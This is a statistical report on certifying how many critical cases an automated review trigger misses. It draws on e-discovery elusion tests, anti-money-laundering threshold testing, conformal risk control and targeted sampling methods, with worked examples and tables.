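Lawyers have tried to estimate recall from two small samples and been misled. *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (Dimm) describes proposals to estimate the numerator and denominator of recall separately, from 385 documents each. In simulations where 1% of documents were relevant, these estimates could be off by 25 percentage points or more, rather than the expected five, because a small error in the estimated number of missed documents becomes a large error in recall. The two-pool certificate accounts for this error, so it guarantees only a low recall when the samples are small.

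Dimm also warns that reviewers may judge borderline documents differently when almost everything they see is irrelevant. An organisation that uses two pools should therefore mix the samples before labelling and not tell the labellers which pool each case came from.

### What the running example would need

The organisation wants to certify a recall of at least 90%. With 190 critical cases caught, it can afford 21 misses, because 190 of 211 is just over 90%. The audit must therefore rule out 22 or more. At 95% confidence this takes

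$$95{,}000 \times \left(1-0.05^{1/22}\right) \approx 12{,}100$$

labels, with no critical case among them. At five minutes each, that is about 1,000 hours of work. It is also more than twice the number of cases that the trigger sends to people in the whole year.

The trigger really does have a recall of 95%, so it deserves to pass. But the audit passes only if all ten missed cases stay out of the sample. For a clean-sample test designed to rule out *m* missed cases, when the true number is *M*, the chance of passing is about

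$$\delta^{M/m}$$

which here is 0.05 to the power of 10/22, or 26%. The audit will probably fail a trigger that is twice as good as it needs to be. Even if the trigger had missed only two cases, it would fail about a quarter of the time. The table shows what other targets would take.

| Recall to certify | Missed cases to rule out | Labels needed, all clean | Chance of passing with 10 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
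| 50% | 191 | 1,480 | 85% |
| 70% | 82 | 3,410 | 69% |
| 80% | 48 | 5,750 | 54% |
| 90% | 22 | 12,100 | 26% |
| 95% | 11 | 22,600 | 7% |

If the 12,100 labels include one critical case, the upper bound on missed cases rises from 21 to 35, which still certifies a recall of 84%. With two critical cases, the bound is 47 and the certified recall is 80%. An organisation that reports the bound it reached, instead of only pass or fail, learns something from every audit. But, as with any zero-failure test, it must not keep drawing new samples until one contains no critical cases.

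To give its trigger a good chance of certification at 90%, the organisation has to plan for some misses in the sample. If it allows up to five, it needs about 39,900 labels, which is 42% of the unflagged pool, and the trigger passes about 80% of the time. Examining that many of the decisions it automated would remove much of the benefit of automating them.

Dimm reached a similar conclusion about clean-sample tests for legal documents. To show a recall of at least 70% with 97.5% confidence, such a test needs a sample of about 12 divided by the prevalence, compared with about 400 divided by the prevalence for an ordinary estimate of recall. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the samples would be roughly 6,000 and 200,000 documents. But Dimm calls the clean-sample test useless because a review is more likely to fail it than pass unless the true recall is above 94%. A reviewer can also turn a failure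 into a pass by deciding that one borderline document is irrelevant.

Dimm instead proposes a multi-stage test that samples from the entire collection, so that any drift in the reviewers' judgement affects caught and missed documents alike. In the version built around 90% recall, reviewers continue until they have found 25 relevant documents. If the software had caught all 25, the result passes. If it had caught 20 or fewer, the result fails. If it had caught 21 to 24, they continue to 50 relevant documents, then if necessary to 100, 200 and finally 400, with a narrower undecided range each time. The limits at each stage keep the overall risk of a wrong decision at or below 2.5% when the true recall is under 85% or over 95%.

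For a true recall of 95%, this test needs 93 relevant documents on average. An organisation where 0.2% of cases are critical would have to label about 46,500 random cases to find that many critical ones. It has only 200 critical cases a year, so it might run out before the last stage. Testing in stages saves a lot of work when the trigger is far better or far worse than the standard, but the organisation would still have to label about 500 random cases, on average, to find each critical one.

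### The elusion test in court

Lawyers have the longest practical experience with sampling what a filter rejected. In US litigation, each side must hand over relevant documents and usually finds them with keyword searches or software. The remaining documents are called the null set, and the elusion test samples them.

A US court ordered such a test in 2018 in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, where the parties had agreed to use keyword searches. The defendants objected to the cost, but Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* reports that the judge found the test reasonable and proportionate. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* adds that the order specified 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, which requires a sample of about 2,400 documents even for a very large collection.

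That sample size has become a habit. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, describe an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399 in the field. It comes from the standard formula for a margin of error,

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}400$$

with a small correction for the size of the collection. The formula assumes the worst case, in which half of the documents are relevant. A margin of two points is reasonable for a rate near 50%, but not for an elusion rate that may be a hundredth of a percent. An article on JD Supra, a legal news site, calls it a major problem that practitioners use such defaults regardless of their data.

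A clean sample of 2,399 supports a much tighter bound than two percentage points. In the running example, it would show that at most 117 critical cases had escaped, for a recall of at least 62%. How the parties read the result matters more. In a 2023 patent dispute, the special master, a lawyer the court appointed to settle arguments over documents, gave 2% as an example of an elusion rate below which parties might agree to stop searching. That benchmark would be useless in the running example, because even a trigger that picked its 5,000 cases at random would meet it, with an elusion rate of only 0.2%.

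In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, special master Favro considered a sample of 2,397 documents from a null set of about 590,000. Two of the sampled documents were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The null set had grown to 662,502 documents by the time he ruled, so he projected that it held about 530 relevant ones. Meanwhile, the other side had proposed a new search term, which found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro wrote that the low elusion rate might be "misleading" and ordered Deal Genius to review 50 more documents from a further search.

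The order was sensible, since reading 50 documents takes little effort, but one of its arguments is weak. Favro doubted the test partly because the sample contained none of the 28 documents. The sample covered only 0.4% of the null set, so it had an 89% chance of missing all 28 even if Deal Genius drew it perfectly. Finding them also didn't contradict the result, which had already implied that hundreds of relevant documents were left. An upper confidence bound would have made this clear from the start, because two relevant documents in a sample of 2,397 are compatible with up to about 1,550 in the original null set.

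Estimating recall directly would often take a far larger sample. Yang and colleagues calculate that when 1% of documents are relevant, estimating recall within five percentage points takes a random sample of about 38,500 documents. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation, Part II* gives the cost of sampling at low prevalence as one reason the elusion test is becoming the industry's preferred check. But a low elusion rate is least informative about recall when prevalence is low.

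Courts can accept this because the legal standard is a reasonable search at a cost proportionate to the case, not a proven miss rate. An elusion sample is evidence that the search was reasonable. If the sample contains relevant documents, the parties examine them and discuss whether to search again. Missing two trivial emails gives the same elusion rate as missing two that could decide the case, but lawyers would treat them very differently. A review trigger for irreversible harm needs a stricter standard, because a second search can't recover money that has already gone.

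### Sampling below the alert threshold

Banks screen customers' transactions for signs of money laundering with software that raises an alert when an amount, pattern or score crosses a threshold. Investigators examine the alerts and report suspicious activity to the authorities. To check whether the threshold is too high, many banks also have investigators examine a sample of cases just below it, which is called below-threshold or below-the-line testing. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking regulator, listed this as good practice in seminar slides, paired with the same check just above the threshold (HKMA, 2023).

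This test is good at showing that a threshold is too high, even with a small sample. If ten of 20 cases just below the threshold are suspicious, the rate there is above 30% with 95% confidence. U.S. Bank, one of the largest American banks, capped the number of alerts its system produced and ran below-threshold tests from 2007. According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, the bank's staff concluded in November 2011 that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report.

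Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank, which had about 30 investigators, stopped the testing in April 2012. A later review of part of the period led it to file more than 2,000 overdue reports on transactions worth over $700 million. The government's complaint, *United States Department of the Treasury v. U.S. Bank National Association* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2018), records a penalty of $185 million. It also describes a part of the system that produced a fixed number of alerts each month, so a customer with a high risk score might not trigger one because others scored even higher. Any organisation that sets the share of cases it reviews by the number of reviewers it employs has the same problem.

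A below-threshold test that finds no critical cases is much weaker evidence than one that finds some. Suppose investigators label 300 cases just below the threshold and none are critical. They have learnt that at most 1% of the cases in that narrow band are critical, but nothing about the rest of the unflagged pool. By the same relabelling argument as before, all the cases further down could be critical and the sample would look the same.

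To extend the 1% bound to the whole unflagged pool, the bank must assume that cases with lower scores are no more dangerous than those in the band. Even then, the bound allows up to 950 missed cases in the running example. A random sample of 300 from the whole pool would give practically the same bound without the assumption.

The assumption also failed in some ways at U.S. Bank. Under one rule, an account that had produced an alert in the past 90 days could not produce another from the same type of check, however suspicious it looked. A limited review of three such checks in 2013 found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that FinCEN calls "productive". These cases could have scores far above the threshold. The bank also left money transfers by non-customers out of the monitoring system, so these transfers had no score and could not be just below any threshold. In one six-month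 period, it failed to report over $12 million in suspicious transfers of this kind. A random sample could have included both groups, but only if the bank drew it from all transactions and not from the monitoring system's records.

Regulators mostly treat below-threshold testing as a way to tune a system, without requiring a bound on what it misses. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) notes that there is no standardised method for setting thresholds, and describes banks that justify theirs with documented statistical analysis. The banks it reviewed generally track the number of alerts, the share that are false alarms and the share that lead to a report, but these measures cover only flagged cases and can't show how much the system misses. In the United States, Stout's *Modernizing AML Transaction Monitoring Model Risk Management*,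 a consultancy's reading of the supervisory guidance SR 26-2, suggests that basic rule-based thresholds may no longer count as "models" that need full validation.

One bank in the Hong Kong review comes closer to an audit of the unflagged pool. It uses machine learning to score each alert, sends the high-risk ones to investigators and closes the low-risk ones automatically. People check a sample of the closed alerts, and the bank tracks the percentage that the software closed wrongly. If the sample is random, this percentage is an elusion rate, and the bank could turn it into a certificate by adding the sample size and an upper bound. The certificate would cover only transactions that had raised an alert. The bank would need a separate sample for the far larger number that had not.

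## How can a threshold be chosen without invalidating its certificate?

The tests so far assume that the organisation fixed its trigger before anyone looked at the labels. Most triggers contain a threshold, such as a risk score above which a case goes to a person. An organisation can reasonably choose a threshold that would have caught enough of its past critical cases, but it can't then use the same cases to certify the trigger in the usual way.

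### Why a tuned trigger looks too good

Suppose the organisation wants a miss rate of at most 5% and has the risk scores of last year's 200 critical cases. It raises the threshold until the trigger misses ten of them, exactly 5%. The 200 scores divide the scale into 201 gaps, and the next critical case is equally likely to fall into any of them. The threshold sits at the eleventh-lowest score, so the next case falls below it with an average probability of 11/201, or 5.5%. There is a 58% chance that the trigger's true miss rate is above 5%.

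The bias is small here because a single score leaves little room for tuning. It grows when a team compares different scores, or rules with several thresholds (an amount, the age of the account, the software's confidence), because every combination is another candidate. Suppose all the candidates have a true miss rate of 5%, so none deserves a certificate of "below 5%". The team runs them on the same 59 critical cases and certifies any that has no misses. If the candidates' misses are unrelated, the chance of a wrong certificate is:

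| Candidates tried | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 63% |

Real candidates tend to miss many of the same cases, so the true figure is usually lower than the table's. But software that tunes a trigger automatically can try thousands of combinations. In the extreme case, a trigger that stores the 59 known cases and flags only those would pass the test and miss every future critical case.

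### Separate labels for design and certification

The simplest remedy is to divide the labels into design data and certification data. The team can use the design data however it likes, then freezes one trigger and tests it once on the certification data. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which uses a proof checker to decide which mathematical answers to accept, proves that this test needs no correction for the thresholds tried during design. The certificate covers the whole frozen process, including the steps that prepare a case for scoring. If an organisation changes how its software reads invoices, it has a new trigger, even if the threshold stays the same.

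Under Lonkar's rule, a system does not qualify for automatic processing if no threshold meets every limit, including the one on the share of cases that reviewers can handle, and nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. A team that does so has used its certification data for design and needs a new certification set.

When critical cases are scarce, dividing the labels can weaken the certificate or leave too few cases to set the threshold. If the organisation uses 100 of its 200 critical cases for design, the lowest upper bound it can certify is 3% instead of 1.5%. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) split its few events among three tasks: fitting a correction, setting the threshold and checking the result. Its method needed at least nine events to set a usable threshold at the 10% level, but the sample for this task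 contained 7.1 on average. Even a sample of 45 cases had too few events 22% of the time, and enlarging it left fewer events for the final check.

A team may want to take several candidates to certification. The Bonferroni correction allows this by dividing the accepted risk δ by the number of candidates *K*, so a zero-failure test with limit *p* needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/K)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a 5% limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence, a trigger must catch all of 59 critical cases if there is one candidate threshold, 90 if there are five, 104 if there are ten and 149 if there are a hundred. The number grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of candidates, *K*. But the correction makes it harder for a good trigger to pass. A trigger with a true miss rate of 1% has a 55% chance of catching all of 59 cases, but only a 35% chance of catching all of 104.

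The count must include everything the team might have chosen. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, counts every combination of method, threshold and number of calibration labels. Its bounds hold for all of them at once, so the researchers can pick whichever combination looks best, as long as they fixed the list before looking at the labels.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

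Bonferroni treats the candidates as unrelated, which wastes data when they are neighbouring thresholds on one scale. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a framework that can use the relationship between them. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit. The p-value is the probability that a trigger with an error rate exactly at the limit would miss as few cases as were observed, or fewer. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe.

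In fixed-sequence testing, the organisation starts with the threshold it expects to be safest and tests it at the full 5% level. If that threshold passes, it tests the next one, again at the full 5% level. It stops at the first failure and can use any threshold that has passed. Here is a hypothetical test on 150 critical cases with a 5% limit:

| Review share | Misses among 150 | p-value | Fixed sequence (needs 5%) | Bonferroni (needs 1%) |
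|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.05% | pass | pass |
| 8% | 1 | 0.4% | pass | pass |
| 6% | 2 | 1.8% | pass | fail |
| 5% | 4 | 12.6% | fail, stop | fail |
| 4% | 7 | – | not tested | fail |

The fixed sequence certifies a review share of 6%, while Bonferroni can only certify 8%, which means 2,000 more reviews a year on 100,000 decisions.

Five tests at the 5% level need no correction here because the organisation stops at the first threshold it fails to certify. The proof, which *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) also sets out, depends on the first unsafe threshold in the sequence. The organisation can reach a later unsafe threshold only by certifying that one. The chance of wrongly certifying it is at most 5%, so the chance of certifying any unsafe threshold is also at most 5%.

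This works only if the organisation sets the order without looking at the certification data. Any such order is valid, but a poor one can result in no certified threshold, because a failure at the first threshold ends the test. For example, when the certificate concerns the error rate among automated decisions, a very strict first threshold can automate too few cases to provide the evidence needed to pass. In an experiment on image classification, Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore ignored thresholds that left fewer than 25 cases. An organisation can also start from several points in the sequence if it divides the 5% among them.

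No way of choosing a threshold removes the need for labels altogether. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) derives a minimum for any method that must both protect quality and reach a target for automation. In this report's notation, with *m* for the true rate, *p* for the limit and η for the accepted chance of rejecting a good system, one part of the result is

$$n \ge \frac{D(1-\eta,\ \delta)}{D(m,\ p)}, \qquad D(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

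The function *D* measures how easy it is to distinguish two rates using data. To certify with 95% confidence that a system's rate is below 10%, and to have at least an 80% chance of passing a system whose true rate is 5%, any method needs at least 115 cases. The ordinary binomial test needed 179, so a better method could reduce the number of cases by at most about a third.

### A guarantee that holds on average

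Conformal risk control needs far fewer cases, but it promises less. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider a setting λ that makes a system more cautious as it increases. For a trigger, a larger λ means a lower threshold and more review. If $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on *n* labelled cases and *B* is the largest possible loss, the method chooses the smallest λ for which

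$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here α is the tolerated average loss. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and the trigger misses *k* of the *n* critical cases, the condition becomes

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The method in effect adds the next case to the sample and counts it as a miss. With no observed misses, a 5% limit therefore requires 19 critical cases, because one miss in 20 cases is 5%. If the organisation sets the threshold at the lowest score among the 19, the trigger will miss the next critical case only if that case scores lower than all 19. The chance of that is one in 20 if the 20 cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

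A high-confidence certificate for the same limit takes 59 cases. The conformal limit of 5% applies to an average over both the labelled sample and the new case, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many organisations each drew their own 19 cases, their average miss rate would be at most 5%. But each organisation uses only one threshold, based on one sample. After 19 clean cases, the true miss rate has a 38% chance of being above 5% and a 14% chance of being above 10%. After 59, those chances are 4.8% and 0.2%.

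Experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues show this variation. They set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed in images of gut polyps and used 1,000 images for calibration. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, within the promised limit, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, nearly half of the runs exceeded 10%.

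An average guarantee can still be useful. Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, chose one for software that finds possible lung tumours because well-labelled scans are scarce. They suggest it could help people who plan for a whole population, such as those allocating treatment resources. An organisation that sets hundreds of separate thresholds could likewise care mainly about the average, but one that relies on a single trigger to prevent serious harm should want the high-confidence guarantee. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid method of this type, but the improved guarantee is still an average.

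Conformal risk control also requires that more caution never increase the loss on any case. A simple score threshold meets this condition, but U.S. Bank's monitoring system did not, because an alert blocked further alerts of the same type on that account for 90 days. A lower threshold could raise an alert on a harmless payment and so suppress the alert on a criminal one a week later. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the method can fail by almost any amount. They fix this by counting a case as missed at a given setting if the system misses it at that setting or at any more cautious one.

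### Stopping at a quantile

Lawyers often read documents in the order that software suggests and stop when they have found enough of the relevant ones. To decide when to stop, they can use a random sample of relevant documents that other people labelled beforehand. A common rule is to stop as soon as the lawyers have read the target share of that sample.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, prove that this rule falls short on average. Their example is a collection of *N* documents, all relevant, with a target recall of 50% and a random sample of *n*. Reviewers stop when they find sample document number *n*/2. The average position of that document in the reading order is $(n/2)(N+1)/(n+1)$, so the average recall is

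$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{N+1}{N}$$

which is below 50% unless the sample includes the entire collection. With ten sample documents from a large collection it is about 45.5%, and with 100 it is 49.5%. The organisation that tuned its threshold to miss ten of 200 cases made the same mistake, since raising a threshold until the count looks right is also a stopping rule.

Lewis and colleagues' solution is to decide in advance how many sample documents the reviewers must find. For a sample of *r* relevant documents, a target recall *t* and a confidence level 1 − α, the number is the smallest *j* for which

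$$P(K \ge j \mid r,\ t) \le \alpha$$

where *K*, a binomial count, is the number of sample documents that reviewers would have found if the true recall were exactly *t*.

To show 80% recall with 95% confidence, reviewers must find 14 of 14 sample documents, 28 of 30, 45 of 50 or 380 of 457. The required share falls from 100% to 83% as the sample grows.

An organisation can set a trigger's threshold in the same way, by lowering it until the trigger catches the *j*th critical case in the sample. It needs no separate certification data as long as it fixed the score and *j* beforehand, because the formula already allows for the choice of threshold. For a 5% limit on the miss rate, the rule requires all of 59 critical cases, or 196 of 200. The table compares three ways of setting the threshold with 200 critical cases:

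| Rule for a 5% limit | Misses allowed among 200 | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate at most 5% | 10 | 5.5% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 5.0% | 45% |
| Quantile rule, 95% confidence | 4 | 2.5% | 2.6% |

The quantile rule keeps the miss rate well below the limit, but this requires extra reviews. A smaller sample makes the rule more cautious. With 59 critical cases, the average true miss rate would be 1.7%. In one of Lewis and colleagues' tests, the highest total cost over 100 repetitions was 14 times greater with 14 sample documents than with 30, because reviewers had to read much further to find the last sample document. Requiring the threshold to catch every sample case also makes the rule sensitive to labelling errors. If a labeller wrongly marks one harmless, low-scoring case as critical, the threshold has to drop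 far enough to catch it.

### How the guarantees performed in tests

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used fixed-sequence testing in *Trust or Escalate* to decide when a language model's judgement can replace a person's. The model compares two answers to the same question and estimates how likely people are to agree with its choice. If that estimate is below the model's threshold, the case goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no judgement. Jung and colleagues set each threshold with 500 human-labelled comparisons and required 90% confidence that the target rate of agreement with people would hold. They repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

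| Task and target | Method | Runs that met the target | Cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% agreement | Fixed sequence, three models | 90.8% | 55.7% |
| Summaries, 90% agreement | GPT-4, threshold tuned to the observed rate | 47.5% | 57.7% |
| Chat answers, 85% agreement | Fixed sequence, three models | 91.0% | 63.2% |
| Chat answers, 85% agreement | GPT-4, threshold tuned to the observed rate | 54.4% | 60.9% |

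Tuning the threshold to the observed rate met the target about half the time, roughly in line with the calculation for 200 critical cases. The valid method kept about as many cases, but it also had the advantage of using three models.

A later test with newer models was less encouraging. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to four datasets with two sets of models and a target of 85% agreement. The method met the target in 37% to 91% of runs, against a promised 90%. Jin and colleagues point out that agreement with people did not always rise with the model's confidence. They trained a better confidence measure, which raised the range to 43% to 95%.

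That explanation seems incomplete. *Learn then Test* shows that fixed-sequence testing is valid in any order chosen beforehand, so a poor confidence measure should make the system keep fewer cases but should not invalidate its guarantee. Chance variation in the test sets or the way the three models' thresholds were set together may have contributed. An organisation should check a certified threshold on fresh cases, because its program may not correctly implement the procedure that was proved valid.

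Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested a system that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The system decides high-confidence cases automatically and sends the rest to a lawyer. With a 95% accuracy floor, it automated 14% of 1,000 cases and got 96.8% of those right. Saka set a separate threshold for each outcome and checked the floor for each over 200 random splits. Accuracy fell below the floor in 1.5% of splits for violations, the common outcome, and in 46% for non-violations, which made up about a tenth of all cases.

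Saka attributes this to the small number of rare cases, only about 50 in each half of the data. But scarcity alone shouldn't cause accuracy to fall below the guaranteed level, because a valid test with too little data certifies nothing and leaves the cases to people. Searching for the thresholds that automate the most cases may have weakened the guarantee. The check is also unreliable with so few cases, since a single error among fewer than 20 automated decisions breaks a 95% floor. The good overall accuracy was almost no evidence of accuracy on the rare cases.

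### For whom the guarantee holds

A certificate limits the miss rate across all critical cases together, so misses can still concentrate in one group. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) studied software that monitors gallbladder operations. Before cutting, surgeons should have a clear view of certain structures, because mistaking one duct for another can cause lasting injury. The software either confirms that view or prompts the surgeon to check again.

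Three experts rated each video, and the majority decided whether the view was sufficient. Xiang and colleagues call a video disputed if two experts found the view insufficient and the third disagreed. They calibrated the software to wrongly confirm at most 10% of insufficient views on average. In a test on 300 new videos, it wrongly confirmed 25 of the 238 insufficient views (10.5%). It wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed views (20.5%), but only 17 of the 199 that all three experts found insufficient (8.5%). The estimate for disputed videos is rough because there were only 39 (the 95% interval is 9% to 37%), but data from 700 earlier videos gave almost the same rate.

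A more accurate model can make this worse. Xiang and colleagues show how with their data, in which 27% of insufficient videos were disputed. Suppose a better model halves the rate of false confirmations on clear videos from 6% to 3%, and the threshold is then adjusted to keep the overall rate at 10%. The rate on disputed videos must rise from 21% to 29%. An organisation that improves its trigger and then raises the threshold to reduce reviews, keeping the overall miss rate at 5%, would shift its misses towards difficult cases in the same way.

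Replacing the average guarantee with a high-confidence one barely helped, because it still covered all insufficient videos together. Xiang and colleagues therefore certified several error rates at once, including those for disputed videos and for groups defined by country and equipment maker. For each threshold, they computed a p-value for every rate and used the largest, a method that *Learn then Test* also describes. Taking the largest needs no Bonferroni correction because every rate has to pass. If a rate is above its limit, the threshold can be certified only if that rate's own test wrongly passes, which has a probability of at most δ.

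The method uses one threshold for all videos, so it requires information about whether experts disagree only for the calibration videos, not during an operation. An organisation could likewise protect critical cases that one of its labellers considered harmless, even though it can't recognise such cases when they arrive.

In the new test, the certified threshold wrongly confirmed 2 of 39 disputed videos. Thirty-nine videos are too few to show by themselves that the rate of wrong confirmations is below 10%, since the upper bound on that rate is 15%. On the earlier videos, the software confirmed about a third of the sufficient views at the right time (a timely sensitivity of 0.332) when only the overall rate was certified. Certifying the rate for disputed videos as well cut this sensitivity to 0.107.

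A less strict option is to protect each group only on average, which gave a timely sensitivity of 0.180. But when Xiang and colleagues repeated the calibration on 1,000 resampled sets of videos, this option exceeded at least one group's limit 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the certified version.

The choice of what to average over matters even without formal groups. Hulsman and colleagues give the example of software that finds nine of ten nodules in one patient's scan and one of two in another's. It finds 83% of all the nodules, but its average detection rate per patient is 70%. Similarly, a fraud trigger can have a low miss rate per transaction because it works well for a few large customers, even though it misses half the fraud against small ones.

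At 95% confidence and a 5% limit, each protected group needs at least 59 critical cases of its own, with no misses, so the running example's 200 critical cases can protect at most three groups. A trigger with a true miss rate of 1% in each group would have only a 17% chance of passing all three tests, because a single miss in any group would fail it.

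## Can targeted sampling reduce the number of labels?

Certifying 90% recall in the running example takes 12,100 clean labels from the unflagged pool, nearly all of them on cases that nobody has reason to suspect. Many triggers produce a risk score for every case, including those they don't flag, so an organisation could label more cases just below the threshold and fewer routine payments. This can save labels, but how many depends on whether the organisation wants a good estimate of the number of missed cases or a guarantee about it, and most published results concern the estimate.

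### Sampling by score band

In stratified sampling, the organisation divides the unflagged pool into bands by score and draws a separate random sample from each. If people find $k_j$ critical cases among $n_j$ labelled ones in a band of $N_j$, the estimated number of missed cases is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_j N_j\,\frac{k_j}{n_j}$$

On average, each band's sample has the same share of critical cases as the whole band. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning its average over many repeated samples is the true number. This holds even if the score is useless, because the score only decides how many labels each band gets.

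Suppose the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases contain 8 of the 10 misses. If each band gets labels in proportion to its size, the bands reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 0.1%, because nearly all cases in both bands are harmless. To minimise the variance, the organisation should set each band's share of the labels in proportion to

$$N_j\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$$

where $p_j$ is the fraction of critical cases in the band. Here the top band, with 5% of the pool, should get about a third of the labels. But as Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, point out, working out this allocation would itself take many labels.

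### Giving each case its own probability

Importance sampling gives each case *i* its own probability $q_i$ of selection at each draw. Let $z_i$ be 1 for a critical case and 0 for any other. After *n* draws from a pool of $N_0$ cases, the estimated elusion rate is

$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{z_i}{N_0\,q_i}$$

where the sum runs over the draws. A case with twice the usual chance of selection turns up twice as often but counts half as much, so the estimate is unbiased. This fails for cases that can never be selected, so every case that might be critical needs a probability above zero.

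Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, derived the best probabilities for a similar estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights and is unbiased only in large samples:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\sum_i z_i/q_i}{\sum_i 1/q_i}, \qquad q_i \propto \sqrt{(1-2R)\,u_i + R^2}$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the model got case *i* wrong, $u_i$ is the model's own estimate of the chance that it did, and *R* is the average of these estimates. If *R* equals the running example's elusion rate, a case that the model estimates has a 1% chance of error is about 950 times as likely to be selected as one it considers certainly safe. For a spam filter with an error rate of about 2.5%, 70 labels chosen this way gave about as accurate an estimate as 200 random labels. The method did worse than random sampling for a cruder model that was extremely confident in some of its mistakes, because the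 method rarely selected those cases.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, both at Amazon, combined the two approaches by using importance sampling within each band. One of their datasets had 342,035 cases and an error rate of 0.44%, so a random sample of 500 would contain about two errors. The table shows the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of each design.

| Design | 500 labels | 2,500 labels |
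|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Importance sampling | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Both combined | 6.3 | 4.5 |

With 500 labels, the combined design was about as accurate as a random sample of 3,200. These results are representative of a larger set of configurations, but an auditor has to choose one configuration before seeing any labels. On a small breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, importance sampling did slightly worse than random sampling (0.92), though the combined design did better (1.65).

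Even a targeted sample can contain too few critical cases. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of software that scans transcripts of AI agents' work for rare violations. For each benchmark, the researchers aimed to have people grade 25 transcripts that the software had flagged and 25 that it hadn't. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the software's recall had wide confidence intervals.

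### Choosing the next case from the labels so far

Active testing updates the selection probabilities as labels come in. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use a second model, called a surrogate, to predict where the model under test is likely to be wrong, and can retrain it after each label. If $q_t$ is the probability of choosing the *t*-th case from those still unlabelled, the estimate is

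$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} v_t z_t, \qquad v_t = 1+\frac{N_0-n}{N_0-t}\left(\frac{1}{(N_0-t+1)\,q_t}-1\right)$$

When all remaining cases have the same chance of selection, every weight is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary sample average. A case with a lower chance gets a larger weight. Earlier labels influence later choices, but the estimate stays unbiased because each choice is random with a known probability. In image classification, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler datasets and about half as many on the hardest.

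### A better estimate with a worse bound

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that random sampling and active testing are both unbiased, so any advantage of active testing comes from lower variance. A certificate, however, has to hold even if the misses occur where the score predicts they are least likely.

Suppose the organisation can label 10,000 cases. It can draw all of them at random from the 95,000 unflagged cases, or it can label all 5,000 cases in the top band and draw the other 5,000 at random from the remaining 90,000. The second design reduces the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses from 9.2 to 5.8.

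But the targeted design nearly always gives a worse upper bound. There is an 89% chance that its sample includes neither of the two low-scoring misses. The organisation then knows of eight misses, and at 95% confidence there could be up to 52 more, so its bound is 60. The simple random sample would find none, one or two misses 92% of the time, giving a bound of 26, 43 or 57 respectively. These bounds are lower because the simple random sample covers 10.5% of the low-scoring cases, compared with 5.6% in the targeted design.

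The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would hide this problem. The fully labelled band has no sampling error, and a sample without misses shows no variation, so 89% of the time the interval would be 8 ± 0, even though there are ten misses. Sawade and colleagues also saw intervals shrink to zero width in small samples that contained no errors, and their intervals contained the true value less often than they should have.

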